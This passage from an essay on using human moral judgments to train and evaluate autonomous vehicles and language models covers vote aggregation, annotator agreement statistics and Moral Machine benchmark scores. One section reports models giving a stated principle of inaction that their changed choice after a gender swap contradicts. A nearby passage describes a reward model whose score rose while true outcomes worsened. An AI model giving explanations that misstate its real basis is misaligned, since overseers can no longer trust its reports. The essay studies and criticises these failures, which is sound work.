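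They argue more broadly that preferences are facts about people, and that no method of combining facts can show what a car ought to do. This is correct, and it applies to every voting rule and every average. Aggregation can still be useful if we add an ethical premise, such as that a fair public vote should settle questions on which reasonable people differ. Someone who accepts that premise can then argue about which method of counting is fair. The premise is more plausible for a choice between passengers and pedestrians than for one between ethnic groups, so somebody has to decide first which questions go to the vote.

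### Ethical goal functions

A recent attempt to turn judgments into a formula for vehicles shows that disagreement remains a problem even in a small and fairly uniform group. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) define an ethical goal function as a formula that scores the possible results of an AV's actions so that the vehicle can choose the best. They recruited 89 people with posters and announcements on a Dutch university campus and analysed responses from 87 after attention checks. Four fifths were between 18 and 24.

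Each participant judged 24 of 30 scenarios. For each one, they read a table comparing two actions on six attributes, then chose one action or neither. The attributes were physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had already lived, whether the car broke the law, and damage to the environment. This list improves on the Moral Machine's in one respect, since it includes injuries as well as deaths and leaves out gender and status.

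The resulting function works in two stages. If one action causes at most a minor injury and the other causes a serious injury or death, the car takes the less harmful action regardless. Gros and colleagues imposed this rule because people in a pilot study had chosen mainly on the basis of physical harm, and no scenario in the main experiment tested it. If both actions fall in the same category of harm, the function adds up weights for the attributes, using one set for severe cases and another for mild ones.

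In the severe cases, participants strongly avoided harming people who had not caused the danger and people with much of their lives ahead of them. They also avoided actions that broke the law. Environmental damage mattered only when it was high. A severe injury had a positive weight of 0.455, which looks odd given that a death had a negative weight of −0.697. Several weights were so closely related that the team removed or merged some before testing the function's predictions, leaving about 14 in each set.

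Gros and colleagues repeatedly fitted the simplified function to four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. It predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, against 50% for guessing. They call this strong predictive accuracy in their conclusion, which seems generous, but a low figure doesn't have to mean a bad function. The function gives every participant the same weights, so if people split 64 to 36 on every scenario, even a perfect version would be right only 64% of the time. The participants did disagree a good deal, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Gros and colleagues attribute this mostly to real differences in values rather than carelessness.

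The participants' comments show that a shared weight can conceal disagreement about whether an attribute should count at all. When asked which attributes a car should never take into account, 21% of participants named legality, while 13% said that it should always count. The function nevertheless gives a severe violation of the law a large negative weight in both sets of cases. That weight is a compromise between people who want the car to obey the law, people who would trade legality off against other things, and people who think it shouldn't enter the calculation, some of whom would object to any weight other than zero.

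Gros and colleagues present the function as a demonstration that the method works, and say other countries would need their own. They plan to show people simulated decisions along with the reasons behind them, and to revise the formula when people object. This could reveal mistakes that nobody notices in a table of attributes, but it wouldn't resolve cases where half the audience objects to a decision and the other half would object to reversing it.

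### Alternatives to a single average

One alternative is to combine people's answers before learning from them. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose that experts first choose which features may count. The public then votes on a small set of dilemmas, and a program searches for rules that match the majority vote on every one of them.

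They tried this on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, using about 15,500 responses from some 1,200 people. Every dilemma set one person against two, a man or boy against a woman or girl, and people crossing legally against people crossing illegally. In all 16, the majority spared whoever was obeying the law. In eight of them, this meant letting two people die to save one, and in four of those eight the two were children. The AMCEs would suggest sparing the two, since the effect of saving more lives is larger than the effect of sparing people who obey the law. But the AMCE for numbers also covers scenarios with up to four extra lives at stake, and here there was only one. An average over millions of mixed scenarios was a poor guide to a specific conflict that a vehicle might face.

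Voting on each dilemma shows what the majority wants in that dilemma without assuming that weights add up. But it discards the size of the majority, so the program treats 51% and 95% alike. The framework relies on expert oversight to limit the risk of a tyranny of the majority. It calls for consulting the public only to break a tie when the experts can't agree.

Majority votes can also contradict one another when a car has more than two options. Suppose a third of people rank braking first, then swerving left, then swerving right. Another third rank left first, then right, then braking, and the last third rank right first, then braking, then left. Two thirds then prefer braking to left, two thirds prefer left to right, and two thirds prefer right to braking, so every option loses to another. Awarding points for each position in a ranking avoids such cycles, but the winner can then depend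 on which other options are available. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, one option wins among five but loses to another when two options that had no chance of winning are removed. A car's options change from one moment to the next, and it would be alarming if a blocked lane on the left changed its choice between braking and swerving right. Giving each outcome a single score prevents such reversals, which is the best technical argument for averaging weights.

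A developer could fit separate models to different camps instead of averaging everyone. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters as a mixture of a few models, and Gros and colleagues suggest looking for subgroups that agree among themselves and giving each its own goal function. Such groups would probably be more useful than countries or genders, because they would be based on how people actually disagree. They would also protect minorities from the distortion caused by borrowing information from other voters, since each minority's model would borrow from its own members. Separate models would describe the disagreement well, but someone would still have to decide how the car should act when they conflict. Noothigattu and colleagues also note that their proof about voting rules would not cover a mixture.

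Another option is to train the model on the whole distribution of answers. If 75% of people would spare the child, the training target is 0.75 instead of "spare the child". The model can then tell dilemmas that divide people from those on which they agree, which it can't do if each example is labeled only with the majority's answer. A designer could then have the vehicle follow the majority in clear cases and use traffic law or a fixed default, such as braking in lane, in close ones.

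The car could also choose at random in proportion to the answers, sparing the child three times out of four. Each minority view would then prevail in its share of disputes. But the car would sometimes do what almost everyone rejects, and two identical crashes could end differently by chance, which a victim's family would not accept as a reason. Choosing at random only in close cases would mostly solve the first problem but not the second.

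All of these methods take people's answers as given. Deliberation, in which people hear one another's reasons before answering, might reduce disagreement before aggregation. It would help most when people disagree because some have misunderstood the situation or overlooked a consequence. When they disagree because some prioritize the child and others refuse to rank lives by age, a long discussion may only make both sides more certain.

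## How reliable are labels made by a few annotators?

A developer can train a driving agent on the judgments of a few hired annotators, who follow written instructions and each label or compare hundreds of examples. A survey like the Moral Machine instead collects a few answers from each of a great many people. Three to five annotators per example is common in AI evaluation, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). Some driving projects have used only one or two people in total.

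An annotator who judges 500 scenarios has time to learn the instructions and may make fewer mistakes. But with so few annotators, personal leanings no longer average out. Suppose people differ in how often they would have a car stay on course, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average of two randomly chosen annotators will typically miss the public's average by about 11 points (15/√2), whether they label 200 scenarios or 20,000. Reducing that error to 2 points takes about 56 annotators.

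### Agreeing on a rule and agreeing on what is right

Written instructions can make annotators agree even when they don't share a moral view. If the instructions tell them to pick the action that kills the fewest pedestrians, two annotators who count correctly will give the same labels, even if one thinks the rule is morally wrong. Their agreement shows that the rule is clear. Agreement is evidence about the annotators' values only if the instructions ask which action is right.

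Five annotators in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) marked which answers to survey questions were socially desirable. Their first labels differed on gay marriage and gay parenting because one annotator was applying a different normative framework. Their labels converged after the team explained that the standard was the prevailing norm in the survey's country, which didn't require anyone to change their own view of gay marriage.

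People can also agree on which option is better but not on what kind of standard makes it better. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), annotators said which of two short phrases was better and by what kind of standard, moral or otherwise. The team rejected six of 113 value-laden pairs, all because too few annotators named the intended kind of standard. Similarly, if two annotators both prefer a car that brakes gently, one out of concern for the cyclist behind and the other for comfort, a preference label doesn't record the difference.

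### Kappa and alpha

Suppose two annotators label 200 scenarios. Both say "stay" on 140 and "swerve" on 20. They disagree on the other 40, and each says "stay" on half of those. They agree on 160 of 200, or 80%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because each annotator says "stay" 80% of the time. If they handed out the same labels at random, both would say "stay" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of scenarios and both would say "swerve" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

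κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 20%. Of the 400 labels, 320 are "stay" and 80 are "swerve", so two labels drawn at random differ 32.1% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.200/0.321 = 0.377. The two statistics are nearly equal here. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha is more flexible because it can handle any number of annotators, missing labels, and ordered scales on which a gap between 2 and 9 should count for more than a gap between 8 and 9.

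The same raw agreement can go with very different kappas, depending on how common each answer is.

| Both "stay" | Both "swerve" | Disagree (split evenly) | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 140 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| 160 | 0 | 40 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

Results like those in the last row occur in practice. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two sets of ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than a point apart, yet kappa was −0.11. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low value can be a useful warning. The annotators in the last row never agree on a single swerve, so an agent can't learn when to swerve from their labels, though the labels may be enough to show that people usually prefer staying. Publishing the counts lets readers see why kappa is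 low.

A kappa from 200 scenarios is also imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.375 runs from about 0.22 to 0.53, which covers both "fair" and "moderate" on the most familiar scale. James recommends reporting the interval and notes that researchers dispute the cut-offs. Labels with a low kappa can still be useful. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that annotators may disagree because the question is ambiguous or because they see it from different perspectives, and both are likely with moral questions.

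These statistics need at least two raters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists four studies that applied them to repeated runs of a single AI model, which measures only how consistent the model's outputs are.

### An agent trained by two raters

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues trained a driving agent on moral comparisons made by two people. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking can't prevent a crash and the car must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The agent receives each scenario as 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

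A codebook defined the "correct" action in each scenario as the one with the fewest pedestrian casualties. That was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying in 60 and swerving right in 40. Two graders applied the rules. Where they disagreed, the team revised the rules and the scenarios, and repeated this until the graders were consistent enough. The team kept no kappa or alpha from these rounds.

The preference data came from a separate exercise. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics, saw pairs of simulated trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A reward model learned to score actions so that

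P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The agent then trained for two million steps on 160 of the scenarios. The agent's reward weighted the reward model's score at 0.7 and fixed safety terms at 0.3.

The agent chose the casualty-minimising action in 17 of the 40 scenarios held back for testing (42.5%). Its accuracy peaked at 90.3% when the team replaced the human feedback with a reward built into the simulated environment. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the agent accurately learned this preference, picking up ethics "as humans live it".

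The raters may well have had such preferences, since many survey respondents also favour inaction. But Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two people do not represent humans in general, and they do not report how many comparisons the raters made or how often the raters agreed. If one rater always preferred staying and the other always preferred fewer deaths, the reward model would have learned to score the two options almost equally, and chance differences in training could have determined what the agent did.

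The test was also small, with 17 correct answers out of 40, so the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 29% to 58%. That range includes the 33% expected from choosing among the three actions at random and the 50% that always swerving left would score over all 200 scenarios.

The agent's choices suggest a training failure. It never swerved left, although that was the correct action more often than any other. That alone would make it depart from the casualty-minimising action in 100 of the 200 scenarios, and Mbrice and colleagues report that it did so, in favour of self-sacrifice, in about half. A reluctance to redirect harm should also have counted against swerving right, yet the agent still swerved right. The raters could have had a reason to dislike swerving left in particular, such as oncoming traffic. Otherwise, the agent seems to have stopped trying that action early in training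 and so never learned when it would be rewarded.

In the caption to a training graph, Mbrice and colleagues describe the reward model as overfitting to "human preference noise", meaning that it had learned accidental features of the comparisons. The graph shows the reward model's score levelling off while the true outcome kept getting worse. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent learned the raters' ethics faithfully. It is also unclear what self-sacrifice means, because the study defines the utilitarian goal in one place as minimising total casualties and in another as minimising pedestrian casualties. If only pedestrians count, sacrificing the passenger to spare them should usually match the label.

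Neither comparison in the study rules out a training failure. One was a "Kantian" agent, which learned to stay on course in every scenario, as its codebook required. An agent that had lost two of its three actions would also pass that test perfectly. The other was the run without human feedback. Its 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve, so it isn't comparable with a final test score. It can't be a share of 40 test cases, because 36 correct would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%. Removing the feedback removed both the raters' values and the reward model, so the improvement doesn't show which of them caused the problem.

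A few extra checks would help to separate the explanations.

| Check | If the raters' values caused the result | If training caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Count the raters' choices between fewer deaths and self-sacrifice or inaction | They usually chose self-sacrifice or inaction | They show no such pattern |
| Keep the same pairs but replace the raters' answers with ones computed from the casualty rule | The agent learns to swerve left | The agent still never swerves left |
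| Repeat the original training from ten random starting points | Swerving left disappears every time | A different action may disappear, or none |

The count requires no training. If the agent passes the second check, the team could add random errors to the computed answers to find out how much noise the training can tolerate. The team should also test the reward model on human comparisons it has not seen, since a model that can't predict the raters' answers hasn't learned their ethics. About 400 new test scenarios would narrow the margin of error on the agent's accuracy to five percentage points. Finding out whether the preference is widespread would then take many more raters.

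### Preference labels for ordinary driving

Most driving projects that use preference labels deal with ordinary manoeuvres. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these methods, identifies how preference pairs are built as the central design choice when an agent learns directly from them. Some projects derive the pairs from moments when an expert took over the driving, and others have an AI model write them.

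In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories to train and test a model that judges driving. Each pair compares a human driver's path with an alternative. The main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs alone and discarded any that were too ambiguous. For one type of training pair, the team assumed that the human driver's path was better. GPT-5 labelled the other type, on which it had matched the main author 82% of the time. If the error rates from the test set also apply to the training set, about 12% of the training labels differ from what the main author would have chosen.

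The finished model agreed with the author on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 41.4% for a standard rule-based score. But the author had preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%, so always choosing that path would have done slightly better. This comparison is unfair to the model, which was not told which path was human, but it does show that the labels mostly reflect a preference for what the human driver did.

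Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters. *DriveJudge* (2026) later reported that a substantial number of the DriveCritic pairs had no clear human preference, even though Song and colleagues had kept only pairs they considered clear. The DriveJudge team removed the ambiguous pairs, which makes the benchmark cleaner but gives an agent trained on the remaining pairs no guidance on ambiguous cases.

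For Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained raters followed detailed instructions to score three possible paths for a car in rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control nearby. Each path started with ten points. Raters deducted two points for violating safety or the law or for reacting too late, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more at their discretion if a path had several faults. The description of the labelling does not include the number of raters or how closely they agreed.

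Even perfect agreement would not show that these weights are right. Under the basic scale, a near miss carries the same penalty as two minor faults, and whoever wrote the instructions made that judgment. It can also influence how a driving agent is trained. Poutine, one system that Xu and colleagues evaluated, used the rater-based score as its training reward.

Model-generated labels can appear to work better than human ones. In *VL-DPO* (2026), agents first learned to imitate the path that people had rated highest, then trained on preference pairs. The agent trained on pairs from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, ended up closer to human ratings than the one trained on human pairs. But the model provided up to 11 comparisons per scene, while the human data had only three. Limiting the model to three comparisons per scene would show whether the advantage came from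 the quality of its labels or only from their number.

A single annotator is sometimes enough. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses human feedback to adapt a car's driving to personal style. A label about how briskly a passenger likes to accelerate only has to be right for that passenger, but a label about how close the car may pass a cyclist also affects the cyclist, who wasn't consulted.

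### Who labels, and what they are asked

Larger datasets of moral judgments about text show how much labels can depend on the annotators. In *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a collection of everyday social and moral rules, 89% of the 137 workers who provided labels were white. Women, younger workers and more educated workers tended to judge actions more favourably. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which used a representative American sample to label text for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness, also found that labels varied with annotators' education.

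With only one annotator per group, researchers cannot tell whether a difference in labels comes from the group or the individual. *MFTCXplain* (2025) had one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English, so a gap between the Persian and Italian labels could reflect a cultural difference or a personal one. The team trained its annotators thoroughly and recorded their backgrounds, but neither step shows which explanation is right. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) collected about six labels per text from 57 students, activists and researchers. This allows comparison between groups, though the annotators had an interest in the topic.

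Information about annotators' backgrounds is useful only if it stays with their labels. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) modelled each annotator separately and identified possible differences between groups, but couldn't check whether politics or demographics explained those differences because the background information existed but wasn't available. Cleaning the data can lose information too. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) found that removing inconsistent judgments helped classifiers, but warned that it might also remove the views of particular groups.

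Instructions can change labels even when the rule stays the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four codes, including one that banned certain dogs from an apartment building. One group of annotators answered factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers applied the code to their answers. Another group read the code and judged whether the dog violated it. For each code, 20 people in each group labelled 2,000 pictures or texts.

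The share of annotators whose answers implied a violation differed between the two methods by an average of 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the code, although the methods should give the same result. People were less likely to find a violation when asked about it directly. The gap remained when the group labelling facts was told what the facts were for. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Training a model on the factual labels and testing it on the direct judgments reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% random label noise.

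A traffic dataset could have the same problem. One team might ask whether a pedestrian was outside the crossing, and another whether the pedestrian broke the rules. If the pattern holds, the first team would record more offenders, and an agent that gives offenders less protection would put more people at risk. The wording of the question may also have affected the answers in Mbrice and colleagues' study. Their graders applied a casualty rule while their raters judged what was ethically appropriate, so the answers could have differed even if the same two people had done both tasks.

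Instructions also determine whether a label describes behaviour or expresses approval of it. Annotators for *NormBank* (2023) marked behaviour in a given setting as expected, okay or unexpected, and the instructions encouraged them to describe social life instead of judging its ethics. On a road where everyone drives slightly too fast, speeding is expected, so a developer who reads "expected" as "acceptable" would teach a car to speed.

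### More annotators or more examples?

The evidence is mixed on whether a fixed labelling budget should go to more examples or to more ratings per example. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per example, on fewer examples, can make comparisons between AI models more reproducible. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. In a simulation in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels across more examples did better at all 15 budgets, significantly so at 14.

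Whether a few annotators are enough depends partly on what the labels are for. In two of Pandita and colleagues' three datasets, measures that compare whole distributions of answers needed fewer ratings in total than measures based on the most popular answer, but they needed 40 to 100 ratings per example. A dataset meant to show how divided people are over a dilemma needs a similar number per example, while one meant only to rank driving systems by average quality probably needs fewer.

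Pandita and colleagues also show that treating each rating as independent makes the evidence from a dataset seem stronger than it is, because annotators carry their leanings from one example to the next. They simulated a model with 30% of its answers scrambled and measured how many ratings it took to detect the scrambling. On social media comments that the same people had labelled in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for a test of accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when they accounted for the batches.

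The total number of annotators therefore matters, as well as the number who judge each example. Two people could supply 400 labels by judging 200 scenarios each, or 40 people could do so by judging ten each. With the 15-point standard deviation assumed earlier, the typical error from personal leanings would be 11 points with two people and 2.4 with 40. The larger group would need more training in total and each person would get less practice, but the labels themselves would cost about the same.

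### What a dataset should report

Anyone who publishes moral labels for vehicles should report:

- how many annotators there were, how many examples each one judged, and how many examples had more than one annotator
- every individual label, with an anonymous identifier that follows the annotator across examples
- the exact instructions, with any revisions, and whether they asked for a fact, the application of a rule or a moral judgment
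- the raw counts of agreement and disagreement, and a kappa or alpha with its confidence interval, calculated before annotators discussed their differences
- how the team recruited the annotators, their relevant backgrounds, and whether any of them worked on the project
- how many examples the team discarded, and by what rule
- which labels a model wrote, and how often it matched people on the same examples

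*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* has an unusually explicit rule for discarding examples. An example stays only if at least two thirds of the annotators choose the intended option and name the intended kind of standard, and fewer than half flag it as unclear. Late ratings can't change which examples stay. Readers need the number of annotators to judge how strict such a rule is. If annotators chose between the two options at random, at least two of three would pick the intended one half the time, but at least six of nine would do so only about a quarter of the time.

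## What does agreement with human data show about a system?

Researchers also use human moral judgments to test systems that did not train on them. Most of these tests involve language models, which some developers hope to build into driving software. A researcher describes a Moral Machine scenario in words, asks the model to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2", and repeats this thousands of times with different characters. The replies give an AMCE for each of the nine factors, just as the visitors' clicks did. The score is the distance between the model's nine numbers and the human ones:

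distance = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Here m is the model's AMCE for a factor and h is the human one. A distance of 0 means the model reproduces the human averages exactly.

### Scores so far

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models on 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios each. OpenAI's GPT-4 had AMCEs above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, against about 0.6 for humans. It favoured women and law-abiding pedestrians by 0.3 more than people did, and pedestrians over passengers by 0.4 more. It also leaned slightly towards overweight people where humans leaned towards fit ones, another gap of 0.3. These six gaps alone give a distance from human preferences of √(5 × 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.78, near the top of GPT-4's range.

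| Models | Distance from the human averages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, several versions | 0.6–0.8 |
| Meta's Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, largest size | 0.7–0.8 |
| Median of the proprietary models | 0.9 |
| Median of the open-source models | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 1.2 |
| Google's Gemma 2, two smallest sizes | 2.0 |

Larger open-source models tended to be closer to people, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. When Meta updated its 8-billion-parameter model from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the distance doubled from 0.8 to 1.6. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

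*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the test to 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The distance from human judgments fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained half of the variation. At that rate, reducing the distance from 0.9 to 0.6 would take a model nearly 60 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, but mainly among small models. Takemoto's estimates imply an advantage of about 20% at 10 billion parameters, which disappears at around 550 billion. The proprietary models' sizes are outside estimates because their developers don't publish them.

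Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put similar dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. They used only the six character factors and recorded how often a model spared the humans, the young and so on. Their distances therefore run from 0 to about 2.45 and can't be compared with the nine-factor ones. Only three models, all versions of Llama, had distances below 0.6. Models did no worse in languages with few speakers than in widely spoken ones.

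### How a coin beats a language model

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what simple strategies would score. A program that tosses a coin in every scenario has an AMCE of zero on all nine factors. Its distance from the human averages is about 1.1, which is closer than the median open-source model in Ahmad and Takemoto's test. The simplest of Takemoto's fitted models also gives a distance of about 1.1 for a typical system with 10 billion parameters. Some of the improvement with size therefore comes from losing preferences opposite to human ones. For example, the two smallest Gemma 2 models preferred to save the smaller group.

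On Jin and colleagues' scale, choosing by coin flip would give a distance of about 0.5 from the Moral Machine's worldwide averages, smaller than for at least 16 of their 19 models. The distance compares averages, and many human averages are close to zero because people disagree or because the feature matters little to them. Coin flips nearly match those averages without reflecting any moral view, so their better score doesn't mean they would make better driving decisions.

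A system that always sides with the majority does much worse on distance. Suppose it always spares humans, larger groups, the young, the fit, women and people of high status, and ignores the other three factors. It would match about 69% of individual human choices, averaged over the six character factors, compared with 50% for the coin. But its distance is 1.6, because each of these preferences is stronger than the human average. Of the 19 models Jin and colleagues tested, GPT-4o Mini had the worst score, largely because it nearly always chose the same way on each factor, including sparing humans over animals 100% of the time.

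Matching the averages makes sense for a model meant to imitate a population, as when researchers use it in place of survey respondents, but much less sense for a vehicle. The human AMCE of about 0.6 for species means that visitors spared the humans in about 80% of choices between humans and pets, so a car that matched it would kill a person to save a pet in about one such choice in five. The formula also ignores the direction of an error, so a car that spared humans 95% of the time would receive the same penalty as one that spared them 65% of the time.

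The formula also penalises a system that doesn't discriminate by gender, fitness or social status. The human AMCEs for these attributes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, rounded to one decimal place. A car that ignores all three but matches people on everything else scores √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.37, while one that also copies the discrimination scores 0, the best possible score.

| Imaginary system | Distance |
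|---|---|
| Copies every human average | 0 |
| Ignores gender, fitness and status, and matches the rest | 0.4 |
| Also ignores age | 0.6 |
| Tosses a coin | 1.1 |
| Always takes the majority's side on the six character factors | 1.6 |

The best score Ahmad and Takemoto found among 52 models was 0.6, the same as for a car that ignores all four of these personal features. A reader could not tell from the two scores alone that one system strongly favours women and the other ignores gender.

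### An exact score from an inexact reference

The result also depends on which people the researcher compares the system with. Takemoto notes that the worldwide averages come mostly from Western participants and that a regional reference might give different results. The GPT-4o models had an AMCE of about 0.2 for sparing the young, while the worldwide human figure was 0.5. In a country where people care less about age, as in much of the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster, the same answers would be closer to the human average.

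Jin and colleagues compared models' answers in each language with the judgments of people in countries where that language is spoken. Llama 3.1's distance from those judgments was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. These differences may come partly from the model, which can answer differently in different languages, and partly from the change in the comparison group. Comparing the model's answers in every language with the same group of people would separate the two effects.

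A model's agreement score also depends on its instructions. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, researchers told models to answer as, for example, an older person or a religious one, then compared the answers with those of the matching human group. GPT-4o scored 0.85 with no persona, 0.71 as an older person and 1.16 as a progressive. Its conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, though real conservatives and progressives had answered almost alike. As a progressive, it also reversed its preference for people of high status. A carmaker could therefore change a model's score by adding one sentence to its instructions.

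Two teams can get different scores for the same model even without personas. In the persona study, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 1.02 and GPT-4o scored 0.85, so GPT-4o was closer to people. Ahmad and Takemoto found scores of 0.7 to 0.9 for GPT-3.5 and 0.9 to 1.0 for GPT-4o, which reverses the order. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, because if 10,000 scenarios are spread evenly over the six character factors, each of those AMCEs has a margin of error of about 0.05 at most. Differences in settings, prompts or answer processing are more likely causes.

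The human averages are uncertain too, but both teams treat them as exact. Their sampling error is tiny because they draw on 40 million decisions, but larger errors come from who chose to visit the website, how often they clicked the wrong option by mistake, and which answers the website allowed. If 15% of clicks were mistakes of this kind, a recorded AMCE of 0.6 would correspond to a true preference of about 0.86, and most of the apparent gap between GPT-4's stronger preference for humans over pets and the human average would disappear.

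The format of the question could change the ranking. Most people reject preferences based on gender, fitness and status when a survey lets them ask for equal treatment. If the reference used those answers, its values for these three features would be close to zero. The car that ignores the three features would then score about 0 and the car that copies the recorded discrimination would score 0.37, so the two would swap places. Moving the reference this far can change any system's score by up to 0.37. Most of the proprietary models have scores closer together than that, so their order may reflect the Moral Machine's format more than differences between the models.

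A simple improvement would be to publish a range of agreement scores for each model, calculated against several plausible sets of human judgments: one forced-choice, one with an equal-treatment option, and one for each region. If a model scored higher than the others against every set, the conclusion that it is closer to human opinion would not depend on one website.

### Matching answers for the wrong reasons

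A system can also match people's answers for reasons they would reject. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 justified their choice in a Moral Machine scenario by citing a principle of inaction. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, both models chose to swerve. The principle of inaction could not have been the real basis for the first choice, since it would have applied equally to the second.

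The researchers picked this case because it was especially misleading, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But it does show why a developer should not accept a model's explanation as evidence of its values. Changing one feature and asking again is a better test, and it needs no human data. It can show that gender affects a decision even if nobody agrees on the right decision.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares five frontier models, limits its claims in the same way. Some of its scenarios change a person from a citizen to an immigrant to test whether this affects a model's choice, but the study makes no claim about which choice is correct. It also warns against treating later models' results on its scenarios as fresh evidence, because the scenarios may be in those models' training data. Takemoto thinks this is less of a problem for the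 Moral Machine because it has too many scenarios to memorise. A model might still have learned the published averages. Researchers could check for this by testing factors that the Moral Machine never covered.

### Would perfect data show that a car is right?

If researchers fixed every problem with the data, so that every adult answered carefully, the options were complete, and nobody's answers changed from one week to the next, a system with a distance of 0 would do what people say it should do. That may not be what it ought to do, since the whole population could agree that a car should hit a homeless person to spare an executive, and a car that did so would still score 0.

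LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using dilemmas as a benchmark is a category mistake. A benchmark combines a set of examples with a measure of performance. In image recognition, the examples have correct labels, so a program that matches more of them is better at the task. When researchers use the Moral Machine as a benchmark, survey data take the place of moral facts. The score measures how closely a system agrees with a group of people on average, but researchers present it as a measure of how ethical the system is.

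His second argument concerns the purpose of dilemmas, which philosophers use to compare intuitions across cases. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing someone in front of it, although the same number of people die and are saved in both cases. Foot's proposal that duties not to harm people outweigh duties to help them is one possible explanation. Philosophers conclude only that if someone has these intuitions, the proposal may explain them. Someone with different intuitions has not given a wrong answer, because dilemmas are designed to have no clear solution.

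This second argument is too strong for the Moral Machine as a whole, which includes many choices that few people would call dilemmas. If a car must hit either a cat or five children, it should hit the cat, and a system that chose otherwise would have failed a reasonable test. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could test a system if philosophers had already established the correct moral theory, but people don't need a complete theory to judge the easy cases. Human data can help identify these cases, since near-unanimous agreement is some evidence that a question is easy. The tests then have to leave out the contested cases, which researchers most want to study.

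His first argument holds up better, and recent papers show why. Jin and colleagues say that the human data describe how people respond and do not prescribe how a system should act. Takemoto says that alignment in his study means agreement with the Moral Machine's averages, not with a universal moral standard. But he also describes larger models as offering more "ethical reliability", and he and Ahmad had earlier written that "larger models generally make better ethical decisions". The distances do not support these claims. By the same reasoning, a model that stopped discriminating by social status would be making worse ethical decisions, because it would agree less with the human averages.

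Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts could reply that agreement with people is the best available measure of ethical behaviour. LaCroix accepts this but calls it irrelevant, because most researchers believe they are measuring something else. This concession means the benchmark would be acceptable if its users called it a measure of social acceptability.

Agreement with Moral Machine data doesn't quite show that people would find a system's decisions acceptable. The Moral Machine asked visitors what a car should do when forced to choose, not whether they would accept the car's decision. Many users spared high-status characters but set the slider for status to equal treatment. They would presumably object to a car that copied their choices, even though it would score perfectly on agreement with them. To measure acceptability, researchers would have to show people a system's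 decisions and ask whether they find them acceptable.

### From public opinion to permission

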